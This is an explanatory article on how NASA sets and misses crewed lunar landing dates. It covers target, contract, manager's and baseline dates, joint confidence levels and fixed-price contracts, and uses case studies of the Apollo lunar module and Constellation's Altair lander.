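# Schedule realism in government lunar lander contracts: how crewed landing dates are set and why they slip

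## How a lunar landing date is set

NASA aims to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, for the first time since Apollo 17 in December 1972. The landing is part of NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis. The Space Launch System (SLS) rocket sends a crew towards the Moon in the Orion capsule. Near the Moon, the astronauts transfer to a separate lander, which takes them to the surface and back to Orion. NASA's Human Landing System (HLS) programme pays SpaceX and Blue Origin to develop one lander each.

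The landing date has moved many times. NASA's original goal was 2028. In March 2019 the White House told the agency to land by 2024 instead, partly to create a sense of urgency, according to *NASA Artemis Programs* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Vice President Mike Pence gave the order in a speech, according to The Planetary Society's *Artemis, NASA's Moon landing program*. In November 2021 NASA changed the date to 2025 at the earliest, and its senior officials acknowledged that 2024 had been unrealistic. NASA later chose September 2026, then June 2027. In March 2026 NASA's Inspector General found that SpaceX's lander would not be ready for June 2027, as quoted in NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026).

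By then NASA had already changed its target. When it rearranged its missions in February 2026, it described early 2028 as its target "since mid-2025" (NASA, 2026). In October 2026 the goal was still 2028 (Beckinger, *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*, 2026; CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). That was also the goal before the White House changed it seven and a half years earlier.

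NASA and its contractors also work to dates other than the ones in these announcements. Those dates get much less publicity, and different people control them. Someone who followed only the announcements would conclude that NASA keeps misjudging the work by a year or so at a time, which is partly right.

### Four kinds of date

| Date | Who sets it | Who holds time in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Target date | The White House or the NASA administrator | Nobody, as a rule |
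| Contract dates | The bidder proposes them and NASA agrees | The company, inside its own plan |
| Manager's date | NASA's senior leaders and the project manager, in a signed agreement | The project manager |
| Baseline date | A senior NASA official, at a formal review | NASA headquarters |

The target date is the one politicians and agency heads announce and tell their teams to work toward. Presidents can set it by directive. New Space Economy reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that contained exploration milestones. Congress usually leaves the choice of date to others, but it votes the money, and nothing requires the funding to match the date. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual assessment of the agency's major projects, reports that the White House requested 23 percent less for NASA as a whole for fiscal year 2027 than Congress had voted the year before,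 while the agency was planning a landing for early 2028. A target can still change how NASA works. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021) found that the agency altered its routine procurement and management practices to try to speed up the 2024 landing.

Contract dates come from a competition in which companies propose schedules, NASA judges the bids, and the winner's milestones go into the contract. These milestones are much smaller steps than a landing. *NASA's Human Landing System* (Creech) lists the two companies' development milestones by quarter. SpaceX's include a fit check for the docking system, a demonstration of propellant transfer (moving very cold fuel between spacecraft in orbit), and the launch of the lander for its uncrewed demonstration. Each company must carry out this landing without crew before astronauts use its vehicle.

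A NASA project manager works to a date in a "management agreement", which NASA treats as a contract between itself and the manager. The agreement includes some schedule reserve, which is time set aside for problems nobody has identified yet, and the manager can use it for whatever runs late. According to NASA's *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025), NASA gives GAO a copy of the document that contains the agreement but does not actively report the agreement to anyone else outside the agency. The public therefore rarely sees the manager's agreed date.

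NASA formally commits to Congress and the White House budget office that it will meet the baseline date, and auditors measure delay against that date. The date is part of the agency baseline commitment, which also covers cost and content. The commitment normally includes more time and money than the management agreement, and headquarters can hold the difference. A manager who has used up the project's own reserve has to ask headquarters for more.

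GAO describes how the developers of an upgraded version of SLS, which NASA has since dropped, reported a one-month delay and covered it with schedule reserve. They had another month of reserve left, and the project was officially on time because it stayed within its baseline.

A target date can be much earlier than a baseline date. In June 2024, NASA's target for the landing was September 2026, while its baseline date for Starship, SpaceX's lander, was February 2028, according to SpaceNews.

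### From first concept to baseline

A NASA project gets its baseline date only at the third in a series of approvals, which can come years after the project starts.

The rules are in NPR 7120.5F, whose current text appears in NASA's *NID 7120.148*. (NASA's index of directives lists a successor as awaiting approval, but GAO was still citing edition F in July 2026.) At each "key decision point", or KDP, one official decides whether the project may enter its next phase, and on what cost and schedule. NASA's associate administrator makes that decision for projects above $2 billion and for others that NASA ranks as top priority. A board of reviewers from outside the project examines the work first, and its chair and the project manager brief the agency's management councils.

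The sequence up to the baseline runs like this:

1. A mission concept review asks whether the idea is feasible. KDP A then lets the project begin Phase A.
2. In Phase A the team writes requirements, chooses an overall design approach and makes preliminary cost and schedule estimates. Reviews of the requirements and of the system definition lead to KDP B. At this point a project of $1 billion or more has to give a low and a high value for its cost and its schedule, each with a probability attached.
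3. In Phase B the team is supposed to finish developing any new technology and complete a preliminary design. The preliminary design review (PDR) judges whether that design is sound in outline.
4. KDP C approves the project for development and replaces the range with a single baseline. The participants sign a decision memorandum that records both the baseline and the manager's agreement. NASA's project management handbook, from NASA (2024), contains a specimen.

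The critical design review (CDR), which judges whether the design is stable enough to build, comes after KDP C, in the second half of the next phase. Even the baseline date that NASA commits to at KDP C is therefore a forecast, made before NASA has confirmed that it has a final design. This is hard to avoid, since Congress wants a commitment before it pays for most of the hardware.

NASA can announce a target landing date years before a lander reaches Key Decision Point C (KDP C). KDP C for SpaceX's lander took place in December 2023, according to SpaceNews. By then, NASA had been announcing Artemis landing dates for more than four years.

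By law, NASA must report to its House and Senate oversight committees if its administrator finds that a milestone is likely to come six months or more after its baseline date, or that development cost is likely to grow by 15 percent or more. If development cost grows by more than 30 percent, NASA must set a new baseline, and it can't keep spending on the project past a certain time unless Congress reauthorises it.

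The six-month reporting threshold runs from the baseline date, so a target date can slip a long way without triggering a report. Starship's threshold is August 2028, almost two years after its September 2026 target. In July 2026, GAO found that the lander's propellant transfer and uncrewed demonstrations were both more than a year late, but that neither delay had yet pushed the project past its baseline.

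NASA's policy allows a new baseline only for the 30 percent cost growth, events outside the agency, or a change or interruption to the project's content, not for lateness alone. This makes the baseline a fairly reliable measure of delay, though the length of a delay depends on which baseline is used. NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft first flew in October 2025, a year after its revised baseline date and more than three and a half years after the original one. Agencies sometimes beat a baseline. A NASA probe that studies the edge of the solar system launched in September 2025, three months before its committed date.

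Some projects have no baseline. Of the 36 projects in GAO's 2026 assessment, 17 had not yet reached KDP C. The Commercial Crew Program, which buys astronaut flights to the space station, follows its own version of the life cycle and never set a baseline.

### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts

A company does most of the work on a lander, so the terms of payment matter as much as NASA's internal reviews. NASA pays in two main ways.

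Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. If the work runs a month late, the taxpayer covers another month of salaries and the company loses little. NASA can tie part of the fee to performance, which gives it some leverage, but a company that loses part of its fee still recovers its costs. On the other hand, NASA can change the design, add tests or pay for extra shifts without renegotiating the whole contract, and the company has no financial reason to skimp on testing.

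NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination* (2026) reports billions of dollars in cost increases and years of delay across four Artemis systems, none of them landers, that NASA has decided to cancel or repurpose. Their contracts are worth $5.9 billion in total. One of the systems, a rocket adapter, is on a cost-plus contract with an award fee, but NASA bought another, a habitat module, at a fixed price, so the group does not isolate the effect of cost-plus terms.

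NASA uses firm-fixed-price contracts for both crewed landers, so the price does not rise with the contractor's costs. Each payment milestone is a defined piece of work, and GAO explains that NASA pays for it only after accepting it as complete. A delay therefore hurts the contractor, which has to keep paying its engineers while it waits longer for the next payment.

A fixed price gives the company a real incentive to be quick, but a weaker one than it seems. A company that promises 2026 and delivers in 2028 gets the same price, only later, and the early date may already have helped it win the contract. A company with other uses for the same rocket may also have good reasons to move its engineers to other work for a while. The fixed price covers only the work in the contract, so NASA may have to pay more when it wants something different.

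NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* (March 2026) reported that the price of SpaceX's fixed-price contract had grown by 6 percent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 percent, and that both companies were behind schedule. NASA's small robotic landers, also bought at fixed prices, were late too. Officials planned on an average of 30 months from contract to launch, but by early 2024 the average was 44, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Lunar Payload Services Initiative* (2024). Fixed prices also put financial pressure on the small companies that built these landers, as NASA OIG noted in 2026, and a company short of money has difficulty speeding up its work.

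If the price is fixed and the date is under pressure, only the work can still be adjusted. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that SpaceX's original contract required only a "skeleton" lander for the uncrewed demonstration, with no need to lift off again. NASA later added a liftoff but left life support out of the test, which officials told the Inspector General they did because of risk, cost and schedule. An announced date can hold because the test has been reduced, so two schedules are comparable only if they include the same tests.

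### The joint confidence level

NASA uses a probability calculation to help set the baseline date. For any project above $250 million, its policy calls for a joint confidence level (JCL) at KDP C. The JCL is the probability that the project will meet both a given cost and a given date.

1. Planners list every task that remains and attach a cost to each.
2. They give each task a range of durations, for example a shortest, a most likely and a longest, and do something similar for costs. They can add specific risks, such as a one-in-five chance that an engine fails a test and needs a redesign.
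3. They link the tasks, so that the model knows which ones cannot start until others have finished.
4. A computer draws a duration and a cost for every task at random from those ranges, follows the links, and records when the whole project finishes and what it has cost. It repeats this thousands of times.
5. Analysts pick a date and a budget and count the runs that met both. If 7,000 runs out of 10,000 did, the JCL for that pair is 70 percent.

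Many pairs of date and budget will reach 70 percent, because a later date can make up for a tighter budget. Some runs of the model finish on time but over budget, so the chance of meeting the date alone is at least as high as the joint figure. If the model is right, a 70 percent JCL therefore means at most a 30 percent chance of being late, though news reports tend to treat it as exactly 30 percent.

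NASA's policy is to plan and budget projects at a joint cost and schedule confidence level (JCL) of 70 percent, and to fund the manager's agreement at the equivalent of at least 50 percent. A manager may therefore work to a date that has little better than even odds of being met, while headquarters holds the extra time and money that raise the odds to 70 percent. The responsible official can approve lower figures with a written justification.

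When the budget cannot support a 70 percent probability, NASA's guidance gives officials several choices. They can approve the project at a lower probability, approve it at 70 percent and ask for more money later, or decline to approve it. They can also count on money that NASA has tentatively planned for other projects but not yet committed, so the reserve behind a baseline is not always money that has been set aside. The guidance calls this last option "not preferred" because it makes the link between baselines and budgets harder to see, and it gives HLS as one example.

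When SpaceNews asked about the Starship baseline, NASA called the 70 percent level "a conservative approach". It is more conservative than a plan that assumes everything goes right, but it still leaves close to a one-in-three chance of missing the date or the budget, and the estimate covers only the tasks and risks that the planners thought to include.

### Four tests in a row

A small example shows why the method gives later dates than ordinary planning does. Suppose a lander has to pass four tests, one after another. Each test takes 2 months at best, most likely 3, and 10 at worst. The durations follow a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line from 2 months to a peak at 3, then falls in a straight line to 10.

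If each of four consecutive tests takes at least 2 months, most likely 3, and at most 10, a planner who adds up the most likely durations gets 4 × 3 = 12 months. But the mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its minimum, most likely and maximum values, (2 + 3 + 10) / 3 = 5 months, so the four tests take 20 months on average. The planner's total is 8 months below that average, even though the most likely durations are correct, because each test can finish at most 1 month earlier than its most likely duration but up to 7 months later. The chance that a single test finishes within 3 months is (3 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 1 in 8.

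The 70 percent date also depends on the spread. The variance of one test is 57/18, about 3.17, so if the tests are independent, the total has a variance of about 12.7 and a standard deviation of about 3.6 months. On a normal curve, the 70 percent point is 0.52 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 20 + 0.52 × 3.6, or about 22 months. The chance of finishing all four tests within the original 12 months is 0.36 percent, about 1 in 275.

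At NASA, the same honest estimates of the same tests could produce three different dates. A politician who heard "most likely three months each" might announce 12 months. A manager with a 50 percent date would work to a little under 20 months, and headquarters would commit to 22.

These results depend on the four tests being independent. If one problem, such as a bad valve design, slowed all four equally, a slow first test would mean four slow tests. The mean would stay at 20 months, but the 70 percent date would move out to about 23.6 months. The chance of finishing in 12 months would rise to 1 in 8, because a quick first test would mean four quick ones. Planners have to guess where a real project falls between these two cases.

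### Several systems at once

A landing also depends on systems other than the lander. As SpaceNews pointed out, the Starship baseline did not account for whether SLS, Orion or the new spacesuits would be ready. If a mission needs three systems, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all three are ready is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34 percent. The mission would probably miss the date even if every project office could truthfully report that it was on its 70 percent plan. For the mission to have a 70 percent chance, each system would need a chance of about 89 percent.

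Some causes, such as a budget cut or a government shutdown, delay all three systems together. Because these delays overlap, the chance that all three systems are ready on time rises to somewhere between 34 and 70 percent.

Having a second lander helps more, and NASA now plans to use whichever company's lander is ready. If each lander has a 70 percent chance of being ready and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 percent, and the chance for the whole mission rises from 34 to about 45 percent. The real improvement is probably smaller, because SpaceX and Blue Origin both still have to show that they can transfer propellant in orbit, and problems with that could delay both landers.

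## The Apollo lunar module: a late lander and a deadline that held

Apollo, the only programme that has landed people on the Moon, met its deadline even though its lander was late. On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing "before this decade is out", and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline. Apollo has become the standard example of a firm date that got a lander built, but the lander's first flight model reached Florida seven months behind schedule, and its first crewed flight slipped into 1969. NASA met Kennedy's deadline because its own target date was two years earlier, and because it had the money and the freedom to change its plans.

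### How 1967 became "before this decade is out"

In February 1961 a NASA working group led by George Low, head of human spaceflight at headquarters, estimated that a landing could come between 1968 and 1971. The earlier dates assumed that spacecraft could dock in orbit, while the later dates assumed that NASA would have to build an enormous new rocket. In March Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, wrote that more money for engines could bring a landing forward from 1973 to 1970, as he recounts in *Project Apollo: The Tough Decisions* (2005).

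At a House hearing on 14 April, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, Congressman David King asked whether NASA could land on the Moon by 1967. He understood that the Soviet Union wanted to land by then, for the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Seamans answered that the goal "may very well be achievable". Eight days later, according to Logsdon's essay *Project Apollo: Americans to the Moon*, NASA told Vice President Lyndon Johnson that a first attempt might be possible in 1967 if the country accelerated its effort.

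A draft of Kennedy's speech gave 1967 as the target date for the landing. James Webb, the NASA administrator, saw the draft a few days before the speech and telephoned the speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, to ask for a different date. They settled on the end of the decade. Launius explains in *The NASA Position* that Webb knew from NASA's experience how hard target dates were to meet, and that the change gave the agency two more years to deal with problems. Moving the deadline from the end of 1967 to the end of 1969 lengthened the schedule, counted from the speech, from 6.6 years to 8.6, or by about 30 percent.

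Webb seems to have done the same with the cost. According to Piers Bizony's biography of Webb, as quoted in *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, NASA's staff first estimated $10 billion. Webb objected that they were assuming everything would work every time, and they returned with $13 billion. He then told Congress upwards of $20 billion, and called the difference an "administrator's discount". The story is second-hand and a little too neat to trust fully, but Webb did remind Kennedy in 1962 that he had first told Congress between $20 billion and $40 billion. The direct cost was $20.6 billion, or $25.8 billion with facilities, salaries and tracking, according to The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*.

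### What another $400 million would have bought

NASA kept late 1967 as its internal target. In the autumn of 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight, wanted more than $400 million extra for Apollo and told Kennedy that more money could speed up the landing. Kennedy asked Webb what an earlier date would cost.

In his reply of 29 October 1962, Webb put the chance of meeting a target date set so far ahead at "no better than fifty-fifty", but called the odds of landing within the decade "excellent". He explained that NASA chose a difficult date and scheduled the work against it to keep up the pace. In today's terms, the target of late 1967 was a manager's date and the end of 1969 was the commitment. The odds were Webb's judgement, since NASA had no joint confidence calculation to base them on.

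David Bell, the budget director, set out four options in his *Memorandum for the President* (November 1962). The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Target date for the landing | Fiscal 1963 | Fiscal 1964 | Total, fiscal 1963–67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1966 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 16.9 |
| Mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| Late 1967 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| Late 1968 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 14.7 |

The mid-1967 plan cost no more over five years than the late-1967 plan, because it only moved spending to earlier years. Gaining a full year would have cost $1.8 billion more. Bell warned that these were planning dates, not forecasts, and that a slip of as much as a year "must be anticipated". Allowing for such a slip, late 1968 was about the latest target that could still produce a landing within the decade.

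The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records Kennedy's discussion of the extra money with his advisers on 21 November. Holmes had a chart on which the money moved the first landing from October 1967 to May 1967. Kennedy asked Webb whether $440 million would save six months, and Webb doubted it. He thought the money would give some protection against delay, but that a sudden build-up involving thousands of people would create crises of its own. When Kennedy asked how far Gemini, the two-man spacecraft, had slipped, Webb objected to the word "slip", although its first crewed flight had been delayed by four months.

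Seamans agreed that NASA could write a schedule six months shorter. But he said the schedule's dates were for managing the work, and people needed "a fighting chance" of meeting them, not a guarantee. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, cited Mercury, NASA's first crewed programme, which was planned to take 18 to 24 months and took 39. A structural problem in its Atlas rocket had by itself taken six or eight months. Dryden said such delays were one reason NASA disliked committing publicly to 1967, although to keep the pressure on "you schedule it as tight as you can".

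Webb proposed that the extra funds wait for the next year's budget, and Kennedy accepted, according to Compton's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (1989). NASA has since concluded, in *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, that the money would probably have made no significant difference, because the schedule depended on the lander and its designers faced technical problems that money could not solve. Webb's list of what the $427 million would pay for supports that judgement, though nobody can test it. The list covered rocket contractors, hardware for the Apollo spacecraft and an earlier Gemini rendezvous, but did not mention the lander.

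### Grumman's lander

NASA had announced Grumman as the lander's builder on 7 November 1962, two weeks before the meeting. North American Aviation, which built the main Apollo spacecraft, had almost a year's head start because NASA had taken until then to settle how to reach the Moon. Several earlier plans had no separate lander. NASA chose lunar orbit rendezvous, in which the main spacecraft stays in orbit around the Moon while a small separate craft lands and returns to it. Launius, in *The Lunar Module*, judges that NASA began the lander a year too late and that the project then ran consistently behind schedule and over budget.

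The lunar module (LM) had a descent stage, which landed it, and an ascent stage, which brought the crew back up. For the crew to leave the Moon, explosive bolts had to fire, a guillotine had to cut the wires between the stages, and the ascent engine had to light, all together. *Lessons from the Lunar Module Program* (Erickson, 2019), a study of Joseph Gavin's experience at Grumman, points out that engineers could test each step on Earth but not the combination. One of its lessons is that real innovation makes cost and schedule unpredictable.

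Weight was an early problem. Grumman proposed a lander with a mass of 9,000 kilograms, but larger propellant tanks needed a larger structure around them, and the target rose to between 12,700 and 13,600 kilograms, according to Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson (1979), in *Chariots for Apollo*. NASA could allow this only because it expected the Saturn V rocket to lift 3,400 kilograms more than planned. The lander was still overweight at the end of 1966. Grumman used very thin wire to save weight, but some of it broke during handling, and technicians had to find and repair the breaks.

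The ascent engine took the longest to fix. Bell Aerospace began work on it in July 1963 and struggled with combustion chamber erosion and unstable burning, which can destroy an engine. In 1967, the descent engine was passing its final qualification tests, but Bell had not yet started those tests on the ascent engine. NASA hired a second company, Rocketdyne, in August 1967 to develop an alternative in parallel, and Rocketdyne later won the work. The instability worried NASA until June 1968, according to Brooks and colleagues.

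By then Grumman had been in trouble for years. In July 1965 it asked NASA to relax the rules on qualification testing and to accept landers at the launch site that were not fully equipped. Brooks and colleagues report that Joseph Shea, who ran the Apollo spacecraft office, refused. Accepting incomplete landers would have improved the delivery dates and moved the unfinished work to Florida. They also report that from late 1965 Grumman was forecasting delays "virtually across the board", and that NASA's project officer expected it to overspend by $24 million by the end of June 1966, mostly because of subcontractors.

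| Event | Planned | Actual | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight lander (LM-1) reaches Florida | 16 November 1966 | 27 June 1967 | 7 months |
| First flight without crew (Apollo 5) | About March 1967 | 22 January 1968 | 10 months |
| First flight with crew (Apollo 9) | By the end of 1968 | 3 March 1969 | At least 2 months |
| First landing (Apollo 11) | Late 1967 | 20 July 1969 | About 19 months |

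NASA set these planned dates at different times, which makes the flights with more recently set dates look closer to schedule. The landing date goes back to 1961, while the plan for the first crewed lander flight dates from 1968 and already included years of slips.

Brooks and colleagues attribute LM-1's late delivery to manufacturing difficulties and then to design changes after a fatal fire in another Apollo spacecraft. After LM-1 arrived, technicians had to repair leaks in its propellant system. Contractors tended to blame their lateness on changes NASA had ordered. Low, who took over the Apollo spacecraft office in 1967, rejected that excuse because NASA had been approving only flight-safety changes to the early spacecraft for about six months.

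### Fewer test flights

NASA made up part of the lost time by flying fewer tests. In 1963 George Mueller, who replaced Holmes, asked two experienced NASA engineers from outside Apollo, John Disher and Del Tischler, to assess the programme. They reported on 28 September that NASA was unlikely to land within the decade at acceptable risk, and that the first attempt would probably come in late 1971. According to Logsdon, Seamans found the briefing unsatisfactory and, by some accounts, asked for the material to be destroyed.

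Mueller took the forecast more seriously. A month after the briefing, he announced "all-up" testing, in which a rocket's first flight uses all its working stages and carries a complete spacecraft. Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers were used to testing a rocket step by step. Mueller cut the planned uncrewed flights of the Saturn V from six to three and dropped crewed flights on the smaller Saturn I. Von Braun later agreed that without all-up testing the landing could not have come as early as 1969.

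NASA saved time by accepting more risk. The first Saturn V flight, in November 1967, met all its objectives. On the second, in April 1968, each of the three stages had a separate failure, but the next Saturn V still carried astronauts. NASA took a similar risk with the lander in March 1968, when it dropped a planned second uncrewed flight after Apollo 5. Disher and Tischler had forecast a landing more than two years later than it happened, but they had assessed the programme as it stood before Mueller changed the test plan.

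### The fire of January 1967

On 27 January 1967 a fire during a countdown test killed Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee inside their Apollo spacecraft, less than four weeks before they were due to fly. The review board found deficiencies in the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control. NASA first flew a crew in an Apollo spacecraft on 11 October 1968, almost 20 months after the original launch date.

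It is harder to say how much the fire delayed the landing. According to NASA, the planned landing had already slipped to late 1968, and the fire delayed the overall schedule by more than a year. But Logsdon reports that by the end of 1966, before the fire, Apollo's managers in Washington were saying publicly that a landing attempt would be difficult before the second half of 1969. That December, von Braun suggested in a magazine interview that 1968 was possible, and Webb sent him an annoyed memorandum. The landing took place in July 1969, at the start of the half-year the managers had named.

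The delays probably overlapped. Grumman was still finishing the lander while North American rebuilt its spacecraft, so most of those 20 months did not delay the landing. But some of Grumman's delay came from changes made after the fire, and nobody knows how quickly it would have finished without them.

### Sending Apollo 8 without a lander

NASA planned a sequence of crewed flights, each identified by a letter. Mission C would test the main spacecraft in Earth orbit, D would add the lander, E would take both farther from Earth, F would rehearse the landing in lunar orbit, and G would land. NASA hoped to fly D by the end of 1968, but its lander arrived in Florida with so many problems that February or March 1969 looked more realistic.

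Low proposed sending the main spacecraft to the Moon in December without a lander. On 9 August 1968 he took the idea to Robert Gilruth, the head of NASA's spacecraft centre in Houston, and that afternoon they flew to Alabama to persuade von Braun. Within ten days NASA had a provisional plan. Webb was shocked at first, then agreed on condition that mission C succeed. In November Mueller was still warning that a failure could damage the whole programme, although the technical risks were probably acceptable. NASA gave final approval on 11 November, and Apollo 8 left for the Moon on 21 December.

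Apollo 8 took the place of mission E, so the lander no longer had to be ready for an extra flight. Apollo 9 then tested it in Earth orbit in March 1969, as NASA plans to do with its new landers in a docking test in 2027. NASA launched its 1969 missions a little over two months apart, and at that pace an extra flight would have moved the landing to about September. Logsdon may therefore overstate the risk when he writes that, with mission D delayed to February or March, a landing by the end of 1969 had become a remote prospect. But Apollo 8 did protect the chance of a second attempt that year, because Apollo 12 flew in November and would have been available if Apollo 11 had failed.

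NASA still kept two sets of dates. In August 1968 its managers planned internally for the D mission on 1 March 1969, the F mission on 15 May and the landing in July or August, and proposed public dates two weeks to a month later. The missions flew on 3 March, 18 May and 16 July. After years of missing its dates, NASA flew the first two missions within three days of its internal plan and the landing mission within the window it had set eleven months earlier. Webb had told Kennedy in 1962 to expect certainty only late in development, and by August 1968 the rocket, the main spacecraft and the lander all existed.

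### The money behind the schedule

NASA's budget rose by 89 percent in the year after Kennedy's speech, by 101 percent in the next and by another 38 percent as it approached its peak of $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965. Contractors' staff grew from 57,000 in 1961 to 376,700 at the end of 1965. Apollo also had the government's highest priority rating, which gave it priority access to scarce materials.

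According to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*, spending on Apollo itself rose from $0.9 billion in fiscal 1962 to $3.2 billion in fiscal 1964, then stayed between $3.2 billion and $3.4 billion a year until 1967. Bell's plan for a landing in late 1967 had spending peak at $4.6 billion in fiscal 1964 and fall to $1.8 billion by 1967. Bell's figures also cover Gemini and supporting science, so the amounts are not directly comparable, but the year-to-year patterns are. When the landing slipped, Congress kept paying at close to the peak rate for years longer than planned. By the end of fiscal 1966, three years before the landing, NASA had spent half of the eventual $25.8 billion.

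Congress cut NASA's fiscal 1964 request by $0.6 billion, and in December 1966 Webb complained that the programme had no financial margins left. By then, though, most of the factories, test stands and launch facilities existed.

### Does a firm deadline produce a landing?

Kennedy's deadline clearly influenced decisions. Von Braun's engineers disliked all-up testing but found it hard to argue against with the end of 1969 approaching, and Low would have had little reason to rush a crew to the Moon in 1968 if the landing could wait until 1971. Managers use early dates to influence decisions in this way, and it worked in these two cases.

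NASA worked to firm dates throughout Apollo and missed most of them. In October 1962 it planned the first crewed Apollo flight for May 1965, but the flight took place more than three years after that date. NASA missed the 1967 landing target by about 19 months, which used up most of Webb's 24-month margin. If Kennedy had kept the 1967 date from the draft of his speech, the same landing would have been late, and his deadline would be remembered as unrealistic.

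The Soviet Union also had a symbolic deadline: it hoped to send cosmonauts around the Moon for the 1967 anniversary of the October Revolution, but never did. Its leaders had approved a Moon programme only in 1964 and never funded it adequately. The programme differed from Apollo in too many ways for a direct comparison, but it shows that even a politically important deadline can be missed when a programme is underfunded.

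Besides a deadline, Apollo had a budget that stayed near its peak while the work ran late, two years of reserve, and managers who could drop test flights, reorder missions and hire a second engine company. Its contracts also helped. They were not fixed-price, as Webb told Kennedy when he asked in November 1962, so NASA could keep adding requirements as it learned what the mission needed. Any of these may have mattered more than the deadline, and one programme is not enough to separate their effects.

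Apollo shows that a government can go from a lander contract to a crewed landing in six years and eight months, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is to happen again. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 percent. Apollo's success is therefore consistent with programmes like it meeting their deadlines only one time in five.

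A forecaster in 1961 would have had good reason to expect a longer delay than Apollo had. The plan allowed from Kennedy's speech to the end of 1967 for the first landing, and Apollo took 24 percent longer than that. Mercury took at least 63 percent longer than planned. With the same overrun, Apollo would have landed in early 1972 at the earliest, more than two years after Kennedy's deadline.

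## Constellation's Altair lander: a 2020 date without the money for a lander

In January 2004 President George W. Bush called for astronauts to return to the Moon by 2020. NASA was to free up resources by retiring the Space Shuttle in 2010, and to fly a new crew capsule by 2014. The agency expected to reach the Moon between 2015 and 2020 on roughly its existing annual budget, adjusted for inflation. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, calculated in 2004 that NASA might need another $32 billion through 2020, about 12 percent more, according to SpaceRef.

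The programme that followed, Constellation, had a lander called Altair. Grumman delivered Apollo's lander late, but construction of Altair never began. NASA had scheduled nearly all of Altair's funding for after 2013, and Constellation ended in 2010.

NASA asked companies to bid for the capsule in March 2005, before it had decided how to reach the Moon. It was still comparing plans that needed as many as nine launches per mission, and considered none of them feasible within its budget. Michael Griffin, who became administrator that April, wanted the capsule by 2011 so that the United States would not go years without a way to launch astronauts. He cut technology research to help pay for it and gave a study team three months to design the rest of the programme.

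The team proposed two new rockets, later named Ares I and Ares V. Ares I would launch the crew in the Orion capsule, and the much larger Ares V would launch the lander. The two spacecraft would dock in Earth orbit and travel to the Moon together. All four astronauts would then go down in the lander and stay on the surface for up to a week.

Under this 2005 plan, NASA would start developing the lander in 2011, test it in Earth orbit in 2017, land one without a crew in 2018, and land astronauts later that year. Seven years is slightly longer than Grumman took from contract to landing, but the plan left only months to learn from the uncrewed landing. NASA treated 2018 as its internal target and 2020 as the limit, according to GAO's *Constellation Program Cost and Schedule Will Remain Uncertain* (2009). James Webb had kept the same two-year margin for Apollo. NASA (2005) cautioned that it could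 not commit firmly to a cost before the preliminary design review, which Altair never reached.

### Where the lander's money was to come from

NASA planned to pay for Constellation by ending the Shuttle and then the International Space Station. The figures below are annual averages in billions of 2009 dollars, from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary Implications of NASA's Current Plans for Space Exploration* (2009).

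| | 2010–13 | 2014–17 | 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Space station | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Ares I and Orion | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Ares V | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Altair | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Constellation reserves | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Altair's funding was to start at $0.1 billion in 2011 and peak at $1.1 billion in 2016, the first year without the station. The averages add up to about $7.5 billion for Altair from 2010 to 2020, with only about a tenth of it before 2014. NASA could afford this only if several things happened in order:

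1. The Shuttle had to stop flying in 2010.
2. Ares I and Orion had to finish development by 2015, so that their combined cost could fall from about $3.7 billion a year to $1.7 billion.
3. The station had to close at the end of 2015.
4. The White House and Congress had to let Constellation keep the money.

The lander came last, so a failure at any step would delay it. The third step was always doubtful. NASA and its partners had spent 25 years planning and assembling the station and would have had about five years to use it. The Review of U.S. Human Spaceflight Plans Committee, led by former aerospace executive Norman Augustine, thought it unwise to stop using the station so soon in its October 2009 report, *Seeking a Human Spaceflight Program Worthy of a Great Nation*. NASA still sends crews to the station.

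### The capsule and its rocket came first

In July 2006, GAO warned in *Long-Term Commitment to and Investment in Space Exploration Program Requires More Knowledge* that NASA was committing itself to a long capsule contract before it had matched the requirements to the money and time available. NASA disagreed at first, then changed the contract.

NASA also knew from the start that its budget would not cover all of Constellation's work in fiscal years 2009 and 2010, so it planned to save money from 2006 and 2007 to last until the Shuttle retired. GAO called this funding plan "poorly phased", and it was listed as a high risk in Constellation's risk-tracking system. NASA then lost $577 million of its 2007 funding. It absorbed the cut by giving up robotic exploration of the lunar surface, and CBO warned that this could push the first crewed landing past 2020, as Satellite Today's *NASA Starved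 For Needed Funds* (2008) reports.

Engineering problems were also adding to the cost. Computer models suggested that the solid-fuel first stage of Ares I might shake Orion too violently. Orion was too heavy, so NASA removed its air bags and planned to bring it down in the sea instead of on land. GAO found that work added to solve such problems had raised the value of the development contracts from $7.2 billion in 2007 to $10.2 billion in June 2009, a 42 percent increase.

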